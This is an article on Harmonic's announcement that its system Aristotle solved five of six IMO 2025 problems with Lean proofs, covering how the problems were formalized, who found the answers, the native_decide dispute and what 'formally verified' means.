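# Harmonic's July 2025 announcement that Aristotle solved five of six IMO 2025 problems

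## What Harmonic announced on 28 July 2025

On 28 July 2025 the start-up Harmonic announced that its artificial intelligence system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Aristotle did not solve Problem 6. Five complete solutions would have earned a human contestant a gold medal, so Harmonic described the result as "gold medal-level". Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded the company, which is based in Palo Alto, California, in 2023. Harmonic made the announcement in a livestream on X, which showed a QR code linking to the proofs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meiburg (2025) posted the link within minutes in *Harmonic*, a thread on the Lean community's public forum.

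Two other AI companies had already reported five solutions to the same problems, written in ordinary mathematical English. Harmonic's proofs are in the programming language Lean, so a program can check every step. The company's claim that nobody needed to read the proofs to know they were right depends on this automated checking.

### The contest and its scoring

The IMO dates from 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six students who have not yet entered university. They attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day and only pen and paper. They must write complete proofs, and an answer alone earns little. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

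About half of IMO contestants receive a medal and roughly 8% receive gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its own result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The medal boundaries vary from year to year with the scores. *IMO 2025 results* (British Mathematical Olympiad, 2025) lists them as 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. Three of the six British contestants won gold with full marks on the first five problems and zero on the sixth, the same profile Harmonic reported for Aristotle. A student who scored zero on Problem 6 and lost a single point elsewhere received silver.

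### Lean, Mathlib and "sorry"

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks mathematical arguments. Harmonic used version 4. Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line is the formal statement. It names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers *a* and *b*, and states that their sum is the same in either order. The proof begins after `:= by`. Here it is one line long and cites `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean that covers exactly this fact. An olympiad proof may need hundreds of such lines, many citing Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

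Lean turns the finished proof into elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates an English problem into Lean, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so it matters that Harmonic's staff wrote the formal statements for the IMO problems.

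Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof or value. If `sorry` replaces the second line above, Lean reads the file, issues a warning and records that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. Achim posted Harmonic's formal statement of Problem 6 on the Lean forum the day after the livestream. It contains `sorry` twice, once in place of the numerical answer and once in place of the proof.

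Harmonic uses the word "solved" in a fairly strict sense. The Harmonic Team's technical report *Aristotle* (2025), published that October, counts a problem as solved only when the system has produced a complete proof in Lean 4 and Mathlib, with no gaps and no partial credit. Geometry problems are exempt from the Lean requirement but still need a machine-verified solution. Aristotle passes them to a separate solver, built on a program named Yuclid, that works outside Lean.

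### The six problems

Only Problem 2 states what the contestant must prove. The other five are "determine" problems, in which the contestant has to find a number or a set of numbers and then prove it correct. The answers below are from *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025).

| Problem | Task | Correct answer | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call a line "sunny" if it is not parallel to the *x*-axis, the *y*-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0; if *n* different lines (*n* ≥ 3) together cover all points (*a*, *b*) with positive whole coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1, how many of them can be sunny? | 0, 1 or 3 | Solved |
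| 2 | Two circles of different size cross at two points; prove that a certain line built from their centres and intersections touches the circle through three other points of the figure. | None needed (proof only) | Solved |
| 3 | A function *f* from positive integers to positive integers is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) always divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*); find the smallest constant *c* for which *f*(*n*) never exceeds *cn*. | *c* = 4 | Solved |
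| 4 | In an infinite sequence of positive integers, every term has at least three proper divisors and the sum of its three largest is the next term; find every possible first term. | 6 · 12^*e* · *ℓ*, where *e* ≥ 0 and *ℓ* is a positive integer divisible by neither 2 nor 5 | Solved |
| 5 | Alice and Bazza take turns choosing nonnegative numbers, Alice keeping the running sum after *n* turns to at most *λn* and Bazza keeping the running sum of squares to at most *n*, and a player who cannot move loses; for which *λ* can each force a win? | Alice for *λ* > 1/√2, Bazza for *λ* < 1/√2, neither at 1/√2 | Solved |
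| 6 | Find the fewest rectangular tiles that can lie on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that each row and each column keeps exactly one uncovered square. | 2112 | Not solved |

Problem 4 shows how finding an answer differs from proving it. If the sequence starts at 72, the next term is the sum of 72's three largest proper divisors, 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The three largest proper divisors of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which also add up to 78, so the sequence stays there and 72 is a valid first term. If it starts at 30, the next term is 15 + 10 + 6 = 31, and the sequence can't continue because 31 is prime and doesn't have three proper divisors. Anyone can try a few dozen starting values and perhaps guess the pattern. Most of the work is in proving that no other first term is valid, and most of the points are for that proof.

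Only six of the 630 contestants earned full marks on Problem 6, and 55 others earned partial credit, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a blog post on the Google result. The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also failed to solve it. Problem 3 was easier than its position suggests, since the third problem of a day is normally the hardest. According to a comment by the AI researcher Greg Burnham, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years.

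### The dates, and the request to wait

Harmonic was the last of four companies to announce its IMO 2025 result. The students sat nine hours of papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. On 19 July, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei reported that an experimental language model had achieved gold medal-level performance. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's statement that the model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in natural language. Google DeepMind announced on 21 July that official IMO graders had awarded its system 35 points. On 23 July, ByteDance Seed (2025), the Chinese company's research arm, published the result of a system that, like Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean.

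Harmonic had its result ready before 28 July. On 21 July it posted a notice saying that the IMO Board had asked it and the other leading AI companies taking part to hold their results until 28 July, to protect the student competition. The notice didn't give a score, but it invited readers to a livestream at 3 p.m. Pacific time on 28 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints the notice in full.

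Most of what is known about the origin of this date is second-hand. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct whom the same post quotes, wrote that companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives in person on 16 July and agreed to announce on 28 July or later. An earlier account appeared in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter relayed a friend's report that the IMO wanted companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony. The commenter also quoted a coordinator, one of the officials who settle the marks, as saying that the IMO's jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's timing "rude and inappropriate". The comment wrongly places OpenAI's announcement before the closing ceremony; a grader who was there said it came after.

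The grader's complaint was serious even without the mistake. In *IMO 2025*, a blog post of 22 July 2025, the grader wrote that an AI company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, staff from another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Press coverage then shifted from the students to the models.

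OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes, replied that the company had spoken to an IMO Board member before publishing and had waited until after the award ceremony, as the member asked, announcing at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," Brown wrote. He said that the IMO had approached OpenAI about two months earlier about a version of the contest in Lean, but that OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and that nobody offered it a natural-language alternative.

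The two accounts are consistent if the request for a longer delay went only to the companies that were cooperating with the IMO, and OpenAI was not among them. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that no formal agreements or regulations governed the participation of AI companies. Even the cooperating companies did not all wait until 28 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the Board had asked companies to wait until their results had been independently verified and the students had received the recognition they deserved, and that his company had since been given permission to publish. ByteDance, which took part by official invitation, also published before the 28th.

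Harmonic kept to the date. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator and regular contributor to the Lean forum, thanked the company for this in Meiburg's thread on the night of the livestream. He pointed out that much of the IMO community spends the days after the contest travelling home and cannot answer journalists.

### The post, the press release and the app

On 28 July, Harmonic published a post on its website and a press release, which differ in emphasis. In the post, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the company wrote that the full proofs "critically did not require human checking since they were formally verified". It also wrote that every solution Aristotle generates is verified "down to foundational axioms" in Lean 4. Read literally, this means that Lean's kernel has traced each proof back to the few basic assumptions of Lean's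 logic. Lean users began to question that description within a day of seeing the files.

Harmonic was more careful in the press release about who came first, calling Aristotle "among the first AI models" to reach a formally verified gold medal-level performance. The qualification was needed because ByteDance had already reported Lean proofs of the first five problems, though it had completed the proof of Problem 1 only after extending its search. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) omitted the qualification, attributing to Harmonic the claim that Aristotle was the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions. Harmonic made a much stronger claim about the product in the press release than in the post, calling Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Neither text gives the number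 of problems solved. Harmonic did disclose on the livestream that Aristotle had not solved Problem 6, and Myers credited the company for doing so.

Both texts also advertised an iOS app for Aristotle. Harmonic opened a waiting list for a test version that day and began to let users in. The app shows a solution in English next to the Lean code that verifies it, and it accepts a photograph of a problem. The company also planned Android and web versions and an API.

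Harmonic justified such a product by citing what it calls "the verification problem". The company argued that as AI systems produce more text and code, their users write less and check more, with software engineers spending more of their time confirming that a machine's code is correct. Harmonic offered no figures for this. Its proposed solution is for the system to accompany each answer with a proof that a computer can check, starting with mathematics and moving later to physics and software. For an olympiad problem, the user would not have to read a long proof, but someone would still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended problem.

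## How the problems were put into Lean, and where the answers came from

Solving an olympiad problem in Lean involves writing a formal statement, finding the answer if the problem asks for one, and proving the statement. In its written announcement of 28 July, Harmonic discussed only the proofs. It later explained, on the Lean forum and in its October technical report, that its staff had translated the problems by hand and a language model had proposed the answers. Aristotle's Lean prover then worked on statements that already contained those answers.

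### "Determine" problems in Lean

Every problem except the geometry one was a "determine" problem. In Lean, such a problem can have two gaps, as in this toy example, which asks for the largest whole number below 10:

```lean
def answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem result : IsGreatest {n : ℕ | n < 10} answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver must replace the first `sorry` with a number and the second with a proof that this number is the greatest member of the set. If the file's author puts `9` in the first gap, the solver only has to supply the proof. Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* calls the version with two gaps "standard mode", since human contestants also have to find the answer, and the version with the answer supplied "easy mode".

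Standard mode has a loophole because Lean checks whether an answer is true, not whether it is informative. In June 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a former IMO gold medallist, listed "what is this number" questions among the issues that made any claim about computers and the IMO unclear. He wrote this in another Lean forum thread, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025).

Problem 3, which asks for the smallest constant *c* that works for all bonza functions, shows the difficulty. "The smallest constant that works" is correct by definition but doesn't give the constant's value. A solver could fill the first gap with that phrase, written in Lean. It would still have to prove that some constant works, but it could finish the proof without finding that the smallest one is 4.

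The proper answer, *c* = 4, requires the solver to prove more. The proof must show that *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n* for every bonza function and that no smaller constant works. The second part follows from one bonza function, which has *f*(4) = 16, *f*(*n*) = 2 for every other even *n*, and *f*(*n*) = 1 for every odd *n*. Since 16 = 4 × 4, any constant below 4 fails at *n* = 4.

In some problems, the loophole lets a solver skip all the mathematical work. Myers gives the example of finding the exponents *n* for which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is 1 and 2, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A solver could instead copy the description of the set of exponents from the theorem statement and submit it as the answer. Lean would then accept the one-word proof `rfl`, which means that the two sides are the same by definition. Myers therefore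 wants a person to inspect every answer and knows of no general way to automate the check.

### Who found Aristotle's answers

The livestream made Myers suspect that Aristotle had worked in easy mode. He wrote in Meiburg's thread that the video seemed to show a file that included the answer and to present that file as the AI's input. Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied the next day that "a separate system proposed the answer", which Harmonic's formal statements then included. The Lean prover received the final answer but none of the reasoning behind it. Achim said Harmonic had nothing more to share about how the separate system worked.

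Myers was therefore right about the prover. Whether Aristotle as a whole had an easier task than a contestant depends on the separate system. Nobody can tell from the proofs, because a theorem containing *c* = 4 looks the same whether a person or a machine supplied the 4. Someone had already asked about this on Harmonic's GitHub page, and Myers suggested that Achim post the explanation there too.

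The mathematician Emily Riehl followed up on 31 July by asking whether the separate system had written the complete statement files or had only proposed answers for people to put into them, and how long each stage had taken. The archived thread contains no reply to either question.

*Aristotle*, Harmonic's technical report, largely explains how the problems were put into Lean. Staff translated each one by hand. For problems with an unknown to find, "a language model with access to basic mathematical programming tools" first generated candidate answers. Harmonic stressed that the staff's translation was the only human formalization in the process, since Aristotle formalized the many lemmas, or intermediate results, in its proofs.

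Someone or something also had to express each proposed answer in Lean. For Problem 3 the answer is just the number 4, but for Problem 4 it is an infinite set of numbers defined by conditions on *e* and *ℓ*. Harmonic did not specify who or what did this, how many candidates the language model produced, or how it chose between them. Aristotle's search can try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, which would be an obvious way to discard wrong candidates, but Harmonic did not describe using it that way.

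The programming tools helped, and the contestants didn't have them. In Problem 4, a short program can compute the sequence from each starting value and print the values whose sequences don't soon end: 6, 18, 42, 54, 66, 72, 78 and so on. Someone still has to find the formula behind the list, but making the list by hand is slow. According to Willison, neither Google DeepMind's model nor OpenAI's had such tools.

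Even so, finding the answers was probably not the main obstacle on the problems Aristotle solved. Andy Jiang, who had started the June thread, looked at early tests of publicly available language models on 17 July and thought they were getting each problem except the sixth right some of the time. He concluded that a strong enough prover with such models could have solved five. He also suspected that a correct guess makes the proof easier to find, so a supplied answer could help a prover even if a contestant would earn few points for it.

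### AlphaProof in 2024

The forum's expectations came largely from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at IMO 2024, a silver-medal result that Google DeepMind (2024) announced that July. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand in that case too.

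DeepMind was more explicit about the answers. It stated that AlphaProof had generated and formalized them, in a passage that the forum user Oktai Tatanov quoted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), a July thread on the Lean forum. Jason Rute, a regular contributor to the forum, recalled that DeepMind asked its language model Gemini for possible answers, translated them into Lean automatically, and had AlphaProof try to prove or disprove each one. By his account, the system disproved wrong answers quickly, so it could concentrate on the good candidates.

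On this account, Harmonic's procedure in 2025 was close to DeepMind's in 2024. In both, people wrote the Lean statement and a language model guessed the answer. The known difference is that DeepMind said its system had also put the answer into Lean. By 2025 DeepMind had dropped the translation, and its Gemini model worked directly from the official English wording (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Most other Lean provers had an easier task than either. Tatanov noted that standard benchmarks, including miniF2F and PutnamBench, normally put the correct answer in the statement. PutnamBench had a separate leaderboard for systems that had to find the answer themselves, but it was empty in July 2025. Rute pointed to a few exceptions, such as Kimina-Prover, whose developers trained it to fill in the answer and then prove it. He thought AlphaProof had set the standard for the IMO, and that people would be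 quick to criticise a system that did not find its own answers. By Harmonic's description, Aristotle meets that standard if the name covers the separate language model as well as the prover.

### Problem 6, translated

Translating a problem into Lean by hand can change its meaning. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and a statement that overlooks this can mean something its writer didn't intend. An incorrect version of a 2001 IMO problem in miniF2F had this fault. Harmonic reported in *One month in*, an earlier post about its system, that it had corrected miniF2F statements that had become trivial or impossible in Lean.

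Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, recommends that several people check each other's statements word by word against the English, in both directions. Formalizing a known human solution is a stronger test, but it takes a lot of work for many combinatorics and geometry problems. Harmonic did not describe how it checked its statements.

The formal statement of Problem 6, which Achim posted at Myers's request, is short enough to check by reading. It starts by naming the missing answer `_ANSWER_`, followed by the English problem as a comment and then the theorem. The table shows the wording of the problem beside a description of the corresponding Lean.

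| English problem | Formal statement, in words |
|---|---|
| A 2025 × 2025 grid | All pairs (*i*, *j*) in which *i* and *j* run from 0 to 2024 |
| Rectangular tiles, possibly of different sizes | A finite set of "nonempty intervals" of such pairs |
| No square lies under more than one tile | Any two different tiles in the set have no pair in common |
| Each row has exactly one uncovered square | For every *i* there is exactly one *j* such that (*i*, *j*) is in no tile |
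| Each column has exactly one uncovered square | For every *j* there is exactly one *i* such that (*i*, *j*) is in no tile |
| Find the minimum number of tiles | `_ANSWER_` is the least number of tiles in any set that meets these conditions |

The least obvious step is treating each tile as an interval. An interval of ordinary numbers contains everything between two endpoints. Here the endpoints are two opposite corner squares, say (2, 5) and (4, 9), and the interval contains every pair whose first number is from 2 to 4 and whose second is from 5 to 9. These pairs form a rectangle three squares by five. The word "nonempty" rules out a tile with no squares.

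In the statement, `GoodCover` is the collection of all permitted arrangements. On a 2 × 2 grid, for example, the two uncovered squares must sit on a diagonal. The other two touch only at a corner, so each needs its own tile and the answer is 2. Once 2112 replaced the first `sorry`, the theorem for the real grid would need a proof that some arrangement uses 2112 tiles and that none uses fewer. Lean's `IsLeast` requires both, and Myers recommends it for all minimum problems.

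Myers would have written other parts of the statement differently. To fit everything inside one theorem, Harmonic introduces `GoodCover` as an unknown collection and then adds an assumption that fixes its members. Myers prefers a separate definition, the way mathematicians normally define a new concept before proving things about it. DeepMind used the single-theorem style for AlphaProof in 2024, and Myers thought this was why its staff did not have that year's Problem 5 ready in Lean on the day they received it. He also wants people to remove comments from a file before giving it to an AI. Achim did not say whether Aristotle had seen the English text.

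Achim also did not explain why Aristotle failed on this problem. The answer may be empty because the language model never proposed 2112, or because Harmonic left it out of the version it posted.

For the problems Aristotle solved, Harmonic's GitHub repository has separate files for the statements alone and for the solutions. Martin Dvořák, another Lean user, was pleased that readers could see how Harmonic had formalized each problem. But Bhavik Mehta, a co-author of the AlphaProof paper, found that the theorems in the statement files did not match those in the solution files. He did not list the differences, and no one from Harmonic addressed them in the archived thread.

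A mismatch does not make a proof wrong, because two statements can differ in layout or notation and still mean the same thing. Myers's conventions require only that Lean treat them as equal after expanding their definitions. But when they differ, a reader who wants to check the theorem that Aristotle proved has to compare the English problem with the solution file, rather than the statement file.

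### The argument over a common version

In June, Buzzard had warned in Jiang's thread that an AI team can choose how to formalize a question, and might privately try several versions until it finds one on which its system makes progress. No one in Meiburg's thread accused Harmonic of this, or reported that any of its statements had the wrong meaning. But two correct translations can differ in difficulty. In Problem 1, a translator can describe lines in the plane, as Myers did, or reduce the problem to one about whole numbers. Ralph Furman, commenting on Myers's versions, wondered whether the whole-number form would be easier to solve. In Problem 4, Harmonic and Myers chose different ways of picking out the three largest divisors, and Harmonic's choice later caused trouble in its proof.

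Myers had argued since January 2025 that all entrants should use one Lean version of the problems, written to conventions agreed in advance. Human contestants normally get a single version of the paper in each language, and he thought letting each company write its own would favour the company's preferred style. On 16 July, the second day of the contest, he published his own Lean statements. He wrote that if several AIs reported Lean results without a common version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". He was also willing to accept another version that the companies had agreed on.

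Jiang objected that some teams, including Google's, might be using an older or modified copy of Mathlib, so an official translation would need adjusting for them. Rute said that only the AI group Numina had publicly announced an attempt, and he doubted it would use Myers's statements. Myers accepted that variety in the statements was useful, since a research assistant should cope with whatever style a mathematician writes in. He suggested testing systems on both their developers' statements and independent ones to show how much the wording mattered.

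After the livestream he asked Harmonic whether it had tried to agree on common Lean statements with other AI companies, and why it had prepared its own instead of having the IMO provide them. He had asked ByteDance similar questions. Achim replied that there were no official Lean statements because there had been no official AI competition. He thought the IMO was the right body to organise one the following year, if it was interested.

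This explained why Harmonic had no official version to use, but left open whether Harmonic had asked for one. Myers agreed that the IMO had not been running an AI competition, but he was concerned with scientific comparison, which needs common statements even without a contest. He also believed the IMO had been ready to supply them. At the start of the event, its Chief Coordinator had asked him about providing Lean versions, and a few days later the organisers concluded that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English.

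Noam Brown's account of how the IMO approached OpenAI about a Lean event also suggests that the organisers were interested, though their plans seem to have been loose. Buzzard had suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers, but by late June he had heard nothing back. No official version appeared, and the two companies that reported Lean proofs, ByteDance and Harmonic, each used their own translation. Their results therefore do not show which system would do better on the same formal problems.

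## What the published proofs contain, and how far they are formally verified

Harmonic published Lean proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, including two for Problem 4. It solved Problem 2 with its separate geometry program. Lean users found no errors in the proofs, but they disagreed about whether all of them were "formally verified". The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use Lean's `native_decide` command, which bypasses the kernel for some calculations.

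### How Aristotle found the proofs

Harmonic described the method in its technical report, *Aristotle*. A language model wrote a proof in English, broke it into short lemmas, translated the lemma statements into Lean and corrected them using Lean's error messages. A search program then tried to prove each lemma step by step, using a model with over 200 billion parameters to suggest steps and estimate which unfinished proofs were most promising. When a step left several things to prove, the program started with the one that looked hardest, since the step was useless unless all of them could be proved. The program also discarded lemmas it could disprove. If the main theorem was still unproved, the language model kept the proven lemmas, added new ones and started another round. Harmonic also retrained the search model during the run on its attempts at the problem, including failed ones.

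### The solutions

For Problem 1, a typical human proof counts points on the edge of the triangle. There are 3(*n* − 1) of them, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two. If *n* is 4 or more, *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* edge points, too few to cover them all, so at least one line must run along a side. The sides are not sunny, so removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3.

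The fact about edges is obvious from a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle instead used permutations without fixed points, meaning rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. If all *n* lines are sunny, they give such a permutation. Each line meets the column *x* = 1 once and the row *y* = 1 once. The column and the row each have *n* points to cover, so every point in them gets its own line. The line through (1, *i*) therefore passes through some (*j*, 1), and the permutation sends *i* to *j*. For *i* ≥ 2, *j* can't equal *i*, because the line through (1, *i*) and (*i*, 1) is parallel to *x* + *y* = 0 and so isn't sunny. When *n* = 3, the permutation swaps 2 and 3, and the arrangement works. According to Harmonic, Aristotle ruled out the construction for larger *n* by examining points up to *n* = 5.

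In Problem 3, Aristotle defined a set *S*, not mentioned in the problem, of all primes *p* for which *f*(*p*) is greater than 1. For every *p* in *S* and every *b*, *f*(*b*) and *b* must leave the same remainder on division by *p*, so if *S* is infinite, *f*(*b*) must equal *b*. If *S* is finite, one can show that it contains no prime except 2. The function with *f*(4) = 16, which rules out any constant below 4, has *S* = {2}. Harmonic cited the set as an example of Aristotle's ability to invent useful definitions, as a mathematician would.

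Harmonic says there is essentially only one argument for Problem 4, and Aristotle's proof follows it. The English draft behind the proof wrongly stated that once a term is smaller than the one before, the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that this is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. A strictly decreasing sequence gets smaller at every step, so it never becomes constant. The draft confused it with a weakly decreasing sequence, which may stay level (78, 78, 78, ...), and with one that merely drops at some point. Aristotle fixed the error while writing the Lean proof and kept the draft's main ideas. Harmonic considers such errors typical of what makes AI proofs in English hard to check.

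In Problem 5, Aristotle introduced the function *f*(*k*) = *k*√2/(2*k* − 1), which gives the threshold for a strategy in which Alice plays 0 until turn 2*k* − 1 and then plays the largest number she can. Bazza's best reply is to play √2 every time, but Alice still wins if *λ* is greater than *f*(*k*).

Suppose *λ* = 0.8. Since *f*(4) is about 0.81 and *f*(5) about 0.79, Alice should wait for turn 9, where *k* = 5. By then Bazza's four moves have brought the sum to about 5.66 and the sum of squares to 8. Alice's limit is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so she can play about 1.54. This raises the sum of squares to about 10.4. Bazza's limit on the next turn is 10, so Bazza loses. As *k* grows, *f*(*k*) approaches 1/√2, so Alice can win this way for every *λ* above 1/√2.

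Aristotle first used calculus to limit what Bazza could achieve, then replaced that argument with a more direct one using `nlinarith`, a Lean command for proving inequalities. To show that *f*(*k*) approaches 1/√2, it used filters, an advanced concept that Mathlib uses to define limits. School students don't need either technique to solve the problem.

For Problem 2, Harmonic used a solver built on Yuclid, a fast C++ program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Yuclid starts from a diagram in which every point has numerical coordinates, finds the geometry rules that hold there, and combines them with algebra to deduce new facts. For example, it can express "*AB* is perpendicular to *CD*" as the equation *AC*² + *BD*² = *AD*² + *BC*². Harmonic discussed the other four solutions in its report but not this one.

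### The English comments and the length of the proofs

The English in the Lean solutions is all in code comments. Harmonic did not mention a separate English write-up in the report or on the forum. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement*, however, links to natural-language translations alongside the formal proofs.

The comments also help Aristotle's search, because the model loses access to its hidden reasoning after each step but can still read the comments it has written. Harmonic argued that the comments in Problem 4 correct the faulty draft for readers, because they follow the structure of the checked proof. Lean ignores comments, so a reader who wants to rely on the English has to check it separately.

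The proofs are long. Justin Asher, a participant in Meiburg's thread, counted 96,000 characters for Problem 1 and 98,000 for Problem 5. The longest earlier solution he found in a collection of IMO problems in Lean had 47,000. AlphaProof's solution to the first problem of 2024 had 6,400. Asher also quoted a line from Harmonic's files that repeats almost the same long expression six times.

Jiang suggested that people might have chosen easier problems to formalize. Myers, who had written the two longest solutions in the collection, doubted that this explained much, since he had set out to formalize all six problems from 2024. He pointed out that reviewers had shortened the human solutions before adding them to the collection, and that he had put generally useful lemmas into Mathlib. An AI that needs a fact missing from Mathlib has to prove it inside its own solution. Myers also found the new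 proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's, and expected shortening a proof to be far easier for an AI than finding it.

Dvořák noticed that Harmonic had left `exact?` in the code, a command that makes Lean search for a theorem that completes the current step. Harmonic's Alex Best later explained in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API* (Kudryashov, 2025) that Lean generally produces the same proof whether the author keeps `exact?` or replaces it with the theorem it finds. The command makes the file harder to read but doesn't leave a gap in the proof.

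### What "formally verified" means

In the strict sense, a theorem is formally verified if Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof that depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these say that:

- two statements are equal if each implies the other (`propext`);
- one can choose an element from any nonempty collection (`Classical.choice`);
- objects that a definition groups together become equal in the resulting collection of groups (`Quot.sound`).

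The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends checking that the list contains only Lean's standard axioms. If there is a `sorry` anywhere in the proof, for example, the list includes `sorryAx`.

The morning after the livestream, Dvořák reported that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 also depended on `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom that came from `native_decide`. He did not list Problems 1 and 5.

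A Lean user can prove some statements by calculation alone. With the command `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself in logical steps. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. This is often much faster, but a fault in the compiler could make a false statement look proved. Libraries can also make Lean run a faster replacement for a function, and the user has to trust that the replacement always gives the same result.

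Alex Meiburg, who worked on Aristotle, listed the uses on 3 August:

| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What the command checked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | How many times 2 divides 8 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | Once, that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements; three times, claims that involve sorting a finite set |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten times, how often a prime divides a number; once, a prime factorization |

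The calculation in Problem 3 is easy to do by hand. In Lean, it is:

```lean
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by native_decide
```

`padicValNat 2 8` means the number of times 2 divides 8, which is 3 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The kernel can't calculate this because Mathlib defines the function using a general search, `Nat.find`, which tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number with the required property. Since such a search might never end, Lean requires a proof that this one will end, and the proof becomes part of the definition. To run the search, the kernel would have to evaluate the proof too, and it gets stuck. Compiled code leaves the proof out and returns 3.

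The kernel can still check a proof of the same fact that doesn't rely on running the search, such as one showing that 2³ divides 8 and 2⁴ does not. Sorting caused the same difficulty in Problem 4. The claim about {1, 2, 3} didn't need `native_decide`, as Meiburg acknowledged, since the ordinary `decide` would have worked.

### The dispute over native_decide

The Lean developer Kim Morrison reviewed Harmonic's uses of `native_decide` and thought they were correct, but called two of them "scary" because running the same calculations directly made Lean report an error. Morrison described the results as "True, but ... not reassuring".

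Myers and Mehta traced the errors to Harmonic's formal statement of Problem 4, which picks out the three largest proper divisors by their positions in a sorted list. The number 4, for example, has only two proper divisors, 2 and 1, so the list has no third item. When compiled, Harmonic's notation makes Lean report an error and return a default value of 0, which is also the value Lean's logic assigns to the missing item. Myers had avoided this notation in his own statement but hadn't thought to warn against it in his conventions, because he didn't expect anyone to use it in a problem.

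Myers argued that if a person has to inspect a proof, as Morrison had to here, it "might be an informal solution, but not a formally verified one". He considered `native_decide` as reasonable as `sorry` in a draft, but thought it should not appear in the finished proof. Niels Voss, another forum member, would also treat it like `sorry` when the author of a proof might be trying to cheat. But if someone could simply replace it with `decide`, Voss would accept the AI's original solution as valid, because the human contribution would be negligible.

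Achim called `native_decide` "a very powerful tactic" and said Harmonic was not eager to give it up. He wrote that the company rarely found it giving wrong results, and that when this happened, Harmonic reported the bug and updated Aristotle to avoid it. He added that Harmonic could switch the command off for any run "with little reduction in performance" if an application required a smaller body of trusted code.

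Achim's defence is reasonable for everyday use, but it doesn't support Harmonic's claim that Lean had verified every solution "down to foundational axioms", which was wrong for Problems 3 and 4. Morrison's review was also the kind of human checking that the company had said was unnecessary. If switching the command off really has little downside, Harmonic could have avoided the problem. In its October report, the company wrote that its software checks which axioms each finished proof uses and rejects "unsound axioms like sorryAx", but it didn't say whether the software accepts `native_decide`.

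There is good evidence that the calculations are right. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), a forum post from December 2025, describes an AI agent that replaces each use of `native_decide` with an explicit proof. GasStationManager tested the agent on Aristotle's IMO solutions and on some by Kimina-Prover, and all the attempts eventually succeeded. The kernel can therefore check these steps in Harmonic's solutions, although it could not do so in the files published in July.

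### The geometry solution

Problem 2 falls further outside the strict definition, since the kernel has no part in checking Yuclid's deductions.

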